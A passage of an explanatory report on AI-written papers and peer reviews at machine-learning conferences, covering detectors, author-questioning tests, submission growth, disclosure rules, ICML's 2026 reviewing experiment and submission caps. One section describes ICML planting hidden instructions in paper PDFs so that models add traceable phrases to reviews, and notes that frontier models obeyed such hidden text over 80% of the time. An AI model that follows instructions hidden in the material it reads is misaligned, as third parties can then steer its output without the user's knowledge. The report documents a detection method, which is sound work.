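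The conversations took 20 to 25 hours, including reading eight of the papers, or about three hours each. Shah used a language model to help him understand the papers. He cares less about whether authors use AI than about whether they can answer for work with their names on it.

With three colleagues, he has since tested a cheaper version called greCAPTCHA. The software generates questions from a paper and its author's statement of what they contributed, and the author answers under supervision. It may ask, for example, why the author made a design choice that the paper doesn't explain, or when the method would fail. The team had 31 researchers answer questions about their own paper and about one they had never seen. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand but scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper.

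Overall, a researcher's score on their own paper was higher than a score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions barely helped, since participants could look up the answers in the paper. At best, the test misjudged about one in five genuine authors. Some participants said the marking was too rigid, and others worried that it would penalise slow typists and people who aren't fluent in English. Authors of joint papers may also be unable to answer questions about a co-author's part.

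An error rate of 20% is too high for testing everybody, since the test would wrongly fail 1,800 of the 9,000 honest authors in the earlier example. It could work better as a second step. Suppose that the detector has flagged 900 machine-written papers and 180 honest ones, that the test fails 80% of the people who submitted machine-written papers and 20% of the honest authors, and that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. The test would then fail 720 people from the first group and 36 from the second, cutting the share of wrong accusations from 17% to about 5%. The organisers would also question 1,080 authors instead of 10,000.

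### AI authorship, carelessness and fabrication

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High detector score | A model probably produced much of the wording | Whether the authors checked it, and whether the rules allowed it |
| Invented reference | Nobody looked up that source | Whether a model or a person introduced it |
| Caption calling results placeholders | Nobody read the final paper properly | Whether the numbers are real |
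| Author can't explain the paper | That author can't vouch for it | Who wrote it, and whether a co-author could explain it |

Only the detector tests directly for AI authorship, and careful AI-assisted work isn't slop. The other three findings are better evidence of slop because they suggest that someone skipped a check.

Enforcing a ban on AI writing still requires a detector, because people can break the ban without making visible mistakes. A rule that holds authors responsible for their work can be enforced by checking for false references and whether authors can answer questions about the work. As with code, an accused author can dispute this evidence more easily than a detector score, which they would have to rebut by proving how they wrote something months earlier.

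None of the four findings proves that results were fabricated. Placeholder captions come closest, but the numbers may be real and the caption out of date. An editor who suspects fabrication has to ask for the code, raw data or experiment records. A paper can fail that check even if a person wrote the prose, the references are genuine and the author is fluent.

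## What rules have academic conferences set for authors and reviewers, and were they followed?

Tracing references and questioning authors can take hours per paper, and the largest machine-learning conferences have to judge tens of thousands of papers within a few months. So they rely mostly on written rules about who may use AI and for what, and they threaten to reject papers submitted by anyone who breaks the rules. Many reviewers have broken them, and conferences have probably caught only a small share of these reviewers.

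### How many papers did ICLR 2027 receive?

In October 2026 Hiemstra put the number of submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000. He attached a screenshot of a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, who wrote that the conference had received more submissions than in all earlier years combined. The last row of a table in the screenshot gives 55,972 for 2026, which is almost certainly the running total since 2013, because ICLR received only 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) covers 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Adding those for 2026 gives 55,638, and the small conferences before 2017 would account for the remaining 334.

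ICLR had posted no figure of its own on its blog by 24 November. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) gives the firmest count, 40,458 papers sent to reviewers for ICLR 2027, after authors had withdrawn another 492. If Hiemstra's figure is right, almost a third of the submissions never reached review. His figure may include papers that the organisers rejected early and abstracts that never became papers, since ICLR asks for an abstract five days before the full paper. Zhou's claim may therefore be true of submissions, but it isn't true of reviewed papers, since reviewers handled more than 53,000 from 2018 to 2026.

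| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 972 | |
| 2019 | 1,565 | 61% |
| 2020 | 2,560 | 64% |
| 2021 | 2,978 | 16% |
| 2022 | 3,375 | 13% |
| 2023 | 4,833 | 43% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 44% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 65% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 115% |

### How much of the growth came from AI?

AI can't explain most of the earlier growth. Submissions for ICLR 2023 closed in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, yet the number of reviewed papers grew by 43%. It had grown even faster in 2019 and 2020. ICLR's programme chairs say much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the work.

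Submissions grew more slowly in other fields that had the same tools. According to Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, submissions to CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, rose by 112% between 2023 and 2026, while those to ICML rose by 277%. The popularity of machine learning and competition for jobs and university places probably account for much of that gap. *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (侯, 2026) describes a Chinese appeal for "slow research", which asked university teachers not to select graduate students by how many papers they had published. Public opinion turned sharply within a month. Papers are also resubmitted. Many of the 18,109 papers rejected or withdrawn from ICML 2026 presumably went to the next conference.

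The jump in 2027 is harder to explain without AI. If the number of reviewed papers had grown by 65% again, ICLR would have had about 31,000, but it had about 9,500 more. That excess, just under a quarter of the total, is a reasonable first guess at what better AI tools added in one year. It could be too low, because AI probably contributed to growth in 2025 and 2026 as well, or too high, because other pressures may have increased at the same time. It also doesn't measure slop, since careful researchers can finish more good papers with coding agents too.

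AI-text detectors don't establish whether authors followed the rules. According to NeurIPS, Pangram classified only 1% of the papers that ICLR accepted for 2026 as AI-generated. But that figure excludes rejected papers, and text detectors can't reveal whether a model ran the experiments in a paper that a person wrote.

ICLR couldn't find enough reviewers, so papers received about three reviews each for 2027, down from about four for 2026. If reviewers were equally reliable in both years, this made the random error in a paper's average score about 15% larger. Reviewers' scores had been getting noisier for several years, and the noise grew no faster in 2027 than before, although a new scoring scale makes the comparison rough.

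### What authors may do and must disclose

ICLR lets authors use AI throughout their research but requires a statement about it in every paper. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI help with proofs, hypotheses, experimental design, data cleaning, the interpretation of results and translation. It only recommends disclosure for drafting parts of the paper, editing code or searching the literature. Oddly, this means that authors must disclose using a model to translate a paper from Chinese, but not using one to draft the introduction.

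| Venue | AI in the paper | What authors must disclose | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Allowed | Help with the research itself, and translation | Possible desk rejection for falsehoods, plagiarism or misrepresentation |
| NeurIPS 2026 position papers | Copy-editing and similar small changes | Any use of AI | Possible desk rejection of any work sent to the track |
| SIGPLAN conferences | Allowed if disclosed | Anything beyond grammar checking | Referral to a publication board |

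SIGPLAN is the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists that publishes papers from many conferences. NeurIPS has a separate AI policy for its main programme.

For the 2026 conference, ICLR desk-rejected every paper in which it confirmed an invented reference. Its software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. These human checks address the false alarms, but Sakai and colleagues would not punish authors for an invented reference alone.

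ICML authors could also insist that no reviewer use AI on their paper. ICML can desk-reject papers whose authors break its rules. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, the organisers also keep the names of people who violated its ethics standards and may give them to other conferences, journals or organisations that ask. Like Ghostty's public list, this could stop someone from repeating the offence elsewhere, but if one conference wrongly lists an honest researcher, that could harm them at other conferences too.

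Few conferences protect authors who disclose AI use. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* analyses 15 policy documents from ten publishers and conferences, including ACM, ICLR and NeurIPS. It reports that the documents specified authors' duties well throughout but gave reviewers almost no guidance on how to treat a disclosure. Only the publisher Wiley stated directly that disclosed AI use in preparing a manuscript is not a reason for rejection.

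According to 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), the researcher Konstantin Grotov received a review that mainly concerned his use of AI, which he had disclosed as required. He accepts that reviewers may question his AI use but wants them to show how it harmed the paper. Honest authors will disclose less if they see disclosures count against them. ICLR could reduce this risk by stating on the review form that AI use alone is no reason for a lower score.

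### Should reviewers be lenient with students?

Programming-language researchers argued about AI-generated submissions in March 2026 on the TYPES Forum, a mailing list for their field. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, Balzer (2026) complained of repeatedly having to review papers that seemed almost entirely AI-generated. They were well written, with formal rules and proof sketches, but didn't make sense as a whole. She could quickly see that a paper was meaningless, but still had to spend time confirming this and justifying her verdict. She also feared that a reviewer in a hurry might accept one. As a first step, she suggested requiring authors to declare their AI use and limiting what they may use it for.

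Aldrich (2026) replied that ACM already requires such declarations. He argued that once reviewers find a flaw that rules out acceptance, they may reasonably stop reading and review only what they have read, especially if the flaw involves misconduct such as undisclosed AI use. He advised telling the programme chair first. ACM was also testing software to detect AI use and invented references, and he wanted a person to verify the software's findings.

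Milano (2026) argued for leniency. She had served on three of the four programme committees for ACM's programming-languages journal that year without feeling overwhelmed by AI-generated papers. The ones she had seen came from undergraduates who sincerely believed they had made a contribution. They knew that papers in the field contain dense sections of symbols, which they couldn't really read, so they generated similar sections that they also couldn't read. She pointed out that a reviewer may be the first researcher in the field to give such a student direct feedback.

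Milano proposed a standard reply that reviewers could adapt slightly for each paper. It would explain why papers should use formal notation sparingly and recommend the proof-checking programs Lean and Rocq, without mentioning AI. Reviewers could send it without reviewing the paper in depth, even at the risk of missing a good idea.

Aldrich and Milano agree that nobody should have to read a hopeless paper to the end. They disagree about whether the author should face a misconduct complaint or get a lesson. An advantage of Milano's reply is that nobody has to prove who wrote the paper. The proof checker Lean would help with correctness, since models are now good at writing proofs it can check, but a correct proof of a pointless theorem still wastes a reviewer's time.

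Her approach is too gentle for people who submit many such papers, because they could give the advice to a model and try again. At ICLR 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no author qualified to review, and about 40% of those came from authors who had submitted several such papers. A kind reply to a first bad paper and a limit on further ones would suit both repeat submitters and students with one idea, who would hardly notice the limit.

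### Who found that AI wrote 21% of reviews?

Reviewers have used AI much as authors have. In his position paper, Ma writes that AI generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference, citing a study in *Nature*. The *Nature* article was a news report, and the figure came from Pangram, the company whose detector NeurIPS used on its position papers.

According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University grew suspicious of wordy reviews that asked for unusual statistical analyses. He offered a reward to anyone who scanned the submissions to ICLR 2026, and Pangram's chief executive responded the next day. The company scanned 75,800 reviews, classified 21% of them (about 15,900) as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half. Pangram made the results public, and Emi (2025) announced them in *Pangram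 Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*.

Pangram had a commercial interest in finding a lot of AI text, but the figure is probably a fairly accurate measure of AI wording. It is a weaker measure of whether AI made the judgements. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classified human-written reviews as AI-written if a model had polished them. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so a flagged review wasn't necessarily a violation. ICLR ran two detectors itself and told area chairs which reviews both had rated entirely generated. The area chairs could take this into account when they reported poor reviews. ICLR has not said how many reviews both detectors flagged.

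机器之心 collected several new complaints about reviews for ICLR 2027. One review began with a chatbot's offer of "a review of the paper". Another asked the authors to explain what a standard deviation is, though it is impossible to tell whether the request was reasonable without the full review.

A more serious problem, according to Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin, is that AI reviewers seem unable to tell a limitation from a fatal flaw. A model can list a hundred limitations of any paper, even the best ever written. Another researcher suggested that a problem is no reason to reject a paper if fixing it wouldn't change the main conclusion.

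### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML tested how much a ban on AI changes reviewing. Its 2026 conference received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. In the main track, each reviewer worked under one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models, except for incidental use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use language models to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, find its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or draft the review.

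Authors wanted the ban more often than reviewers did. Authors insisted on it for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers, and those who also served as reviewers then had to follow it themselves. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy, and half accepted either.

Kim and colleagues then ran two randomised comparisons. In the first, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either policy and switched a random tenth of them to the ban. In the second, they randomly assigned reviewers who accepted either policy, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy, and compared the two groups' reviews of the 940 papers that both had reviewed. The table shows the first comparison.

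| Average outcome | Papers switched to the ban | Papers left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Quality as rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. About half of that difference in quality disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, and when they compared reviews of the same paper, quality didn't differ. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS found that people rate padded reviews more highly even when the padding adds nothing useful, so the higher ratings may not mean better reviews.

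These results show the effect of assigning a policy, not the effect of using AI, because many reviewers ignored their policy. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on some of the randomised reviewers' work, and it classified 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. The ban changed behaviour by only about 13 percentage points on this measure.

AI use itself could still have a larger effect on scores than the policy did. Scores on the same paper differed by 0.002 between the two policies, with a margin of error of about 0.07. If the policy affected scores only by changing whether 13% of reviewers used AI, the margin for AI's effect on one reviewer's score is about eight times wider, or half a point on the six-point scale. Reviewers reported a far bigger gap in use, 22.5% under the ban against 91.5% under the permissive policy, which would reduce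 the margin to about 0.1. Pangram can't detect that somebody asked a model to explain a theorem, so the true margin probably lies between the two. AI use could therefore have a moderate effect on individual scores, but not a large one.

### What reviewers admitted

After the review process, Kim and colleagues sent reviewers and chairs an anonymous survey and received 1,486 valid responses. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one forbidden use. The most common forbidden uses were brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%) and identifying the paper's strengths or weaknesses (14.8%). Another 40.7% had a model check the paper's technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention.

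These shares probably understate the violations. Only about 7% of reviewers responded, and 41% of respondents had won ICML's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. ICML also excluded the people it had already caught. Pangram classified about half of the reviews it checked under the ban as at least partly AI-written, more than twice the share of reviewers who admitted breaking the ban. But some of the reviewers Pangram flagged may have only used a grammar checker, which the ban allowed.

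Reviewers who acknowledged improper or doubtful use mostly blamed heavy workloads, lack of time and uncertainty about the limits. One said the model may have changed their final judgement. The ban did keep many reviewers from using AI, and it restrained conscientious ones most. Of the reviewers who used none and explained why, 61.7% said they were following the policy.

Some respondents thought any permitted use of language models would gradually expand, so only a total ban was defensible. Others thought unenforceable rules mainly "punish honest reviewers". Many wanted conferences to hold people responsible for the reviews they sign, and several proposed that each conference supply a language model that records how reviewers use it. NeurIPS was trying out its own model for reviewers in 2026.

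### How ICML caught violators

To detect reviews written with an LLM, ICML's organisers added instructions to each PDF that a model would read but a person wouldn't see (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The instructions told the model to include two phrases in the review. Software picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The chance of choosing any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so an innocent reviewer would almost never use both. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was commenting on it.

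The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban, and ICML deleted those reviews. It also deleted every review by the 51 people who were caught in more than half of their reviews, and removed them as reviewers. Of the 506 people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who review in return for having their own papers reviewed. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers that depended on them. An earlier version of Agarwal and colleagues' post gave 506 as the number of reciprocal reviewers, and copies with that figure still circulate.

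This is much better evidence than a detector score, because it shows that somebody gave the paper to a model and then used the output. But it catches only the most careless people. Although frontier models obeyed the hidden instructions in over 80% of tests, a reviewer could rephrase the output or remove the trap, which became public knowledge early in the review period. About 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban, and ICML caught fewer than 5% of them. If the survey's respondents were typical, it caught fewer than one violator in five.

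The penalty was also uneven. Reviewers without a paper at the conference had none to lose, while a reciprocal reviewer's co-authors lost a paper over something they hadn't done. The same trap flagged 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy and 1.5% under the ban. ICML took no action under the permissive policy, which allowed reviewers to give papers to a model, so a flag didn't prove that they had broken a rule.

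For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* lets reviewers use AI if they submit their own original assessment and everything they typed into the model. The organisers can then look for large differences between the original assessment and the final review. If a reviewer breaks the policy, the organisers may desk-reject all of that reviewer's papers or restrict their future submissions.

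The rule makes cheating more work, because a dishonest reviewer has to fake an original as well as a review. A model can write both, so the rule mostly deters people unwilling to take the extra step. Honest reviewers can comply most simply by submitting their own rough text, which ICLR says it would prefer.

### Submission caps

For 2027, ICLR also limited each person to 20 papers as an author. Only one of those papers could have no author who was qualified to review. To qualify, a person needs an earlier publication at one of a listed set of AI conferences and journals. ICLR said it would desk-reject excess papers at random until everyone was within the limits.

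In 2026 fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the limit of 20 papers, and none of them had more than 20 accepted. The chairs find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to even 20 papers, but they feared that introducing a lower limit at short notice would hurt junior researchers whose supervisors expect to be co-authors on everything.

The limit of one paper mainly affects newcomers. ICLR defends it with figures from 2026, when the organisers desk-rejected a quarter of the papers without a qualified author. Reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The chairs stress that many of the other papers were excellent. About 3,900 papers had no qualified author, and a quarter of that is almost 1,000. ICLR's published total is 779 desk rejections, so the chairs probably also counted papers that broke the formatting rules.

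This limit is harder on authors without connections in the field. A student whose supervisor has published at ICLR can submit up to 20 papers, while an equally good student at a university without AI researchers can submit one. Experienced researchers from physics or biology count as newcomers too. The easiest way around the limit is to add a qualified co-author who did none of the work, and ICLR acknowledges that the limit has created a market for such "gift authorships". People with connections can get one as a favour, and others may have to pay.

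Submissions more than doubled despite these limits. The limits may have prevented an even larger increase, but the second one could have removed at most about 8% of the papers submitted in 2026, because only that share came from authors with several papers of this kind.

A community that makes acceptance less valuable may not receive fewer papers. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that Chinese researchers didn't submit fewer papers to IJCAI, a general AI conference, after the China Computer Federation downgraded it in its rankings. Visa problems then kept many of them from attending. This one case suggests that people continue to submit as long as a publication still has some value.

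### A duty to review

Conferences increasingly require authors to review. In 2026, ICML authors had to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and anyone with four or more papers had to review or help organise. For ICLR 2027, authors with three or more papers had to review at least six. At least one qualified author per paper also had to review three papers, unless none was qualified.

If each of the 40,458 papers had supplied a reviewer who wrote three reviews, ICLR would have received about 121,000 reviews, close to the 125,000 it obtained. But the reviewing duty doesn't grow in proportion to the number of papers. Someone who submits 20 papers creates a need for about 60 reviews and has to write only six, so other reviewers must write the rest. ICLR could require three reviews for each submitted paper, shared among its co-authors.

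The duty to review is fairer to poor authors than a fee because it takes time rather than money, but it is harder on researchers with heavy teaching loads than on those at companies. It also brings in people who would rather not review, and overworked reviewers told ICML that they had turned to AI because of their workload. Almost four in five of the reviewers ICML caught were reciprocal reviewers, but they may have made up a similar share of all reviewers, so this doesn't show that they cheat more.

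### Fees and early rejection

Some economics journals already charge for submissions, and conferences could do the same. If ICLR charged $100 for every paper after an author's first, and the fee applied to half of its reviewed papers, it would collect about $2 million. That is $16 per review, too little to pay reviewers properly, so the fee would mainly deter submissions. For a company laboratory, $100 is trivial next to the cost of a paper, but for a student without a grant in a low-income country it may be more than a week's living costs. Exempting the first paper would spare most such authors. Waivers for the others would require someone to check who can't pay, and international payments, which put Stenberg off a refundable fee for curl, would be a problem here too.

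Early rejection by area chairs saves the most reviewing time. Spending ten minutes on each of ICLR's 40,458 papers would take them about 6,700 hours, and rejecting a quarter of the papers would save about 62,000 hours of reviewing, at two hours per review. But the saving depends on area chairs recognising weak papers in ten minutes, and a quick reader tends to trust fluent writing and familiar topics, both of which models can produce. An unusual paper in clumsy English is more likely to be rejected.

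Early rejection also deprives authors of reviews, which many value even when their paper is rejected. A researcher in a strong department can ask colleagues what went wrong, but someone working alone may have no other source of advice. Area chairs could reduce this harm by having a second person confirm each rejection and by sending a short explanation, such as the standard reply Milano proposed. At ten minutes each, explanations to the 10,000 authors would take them about 1,700 more hours.
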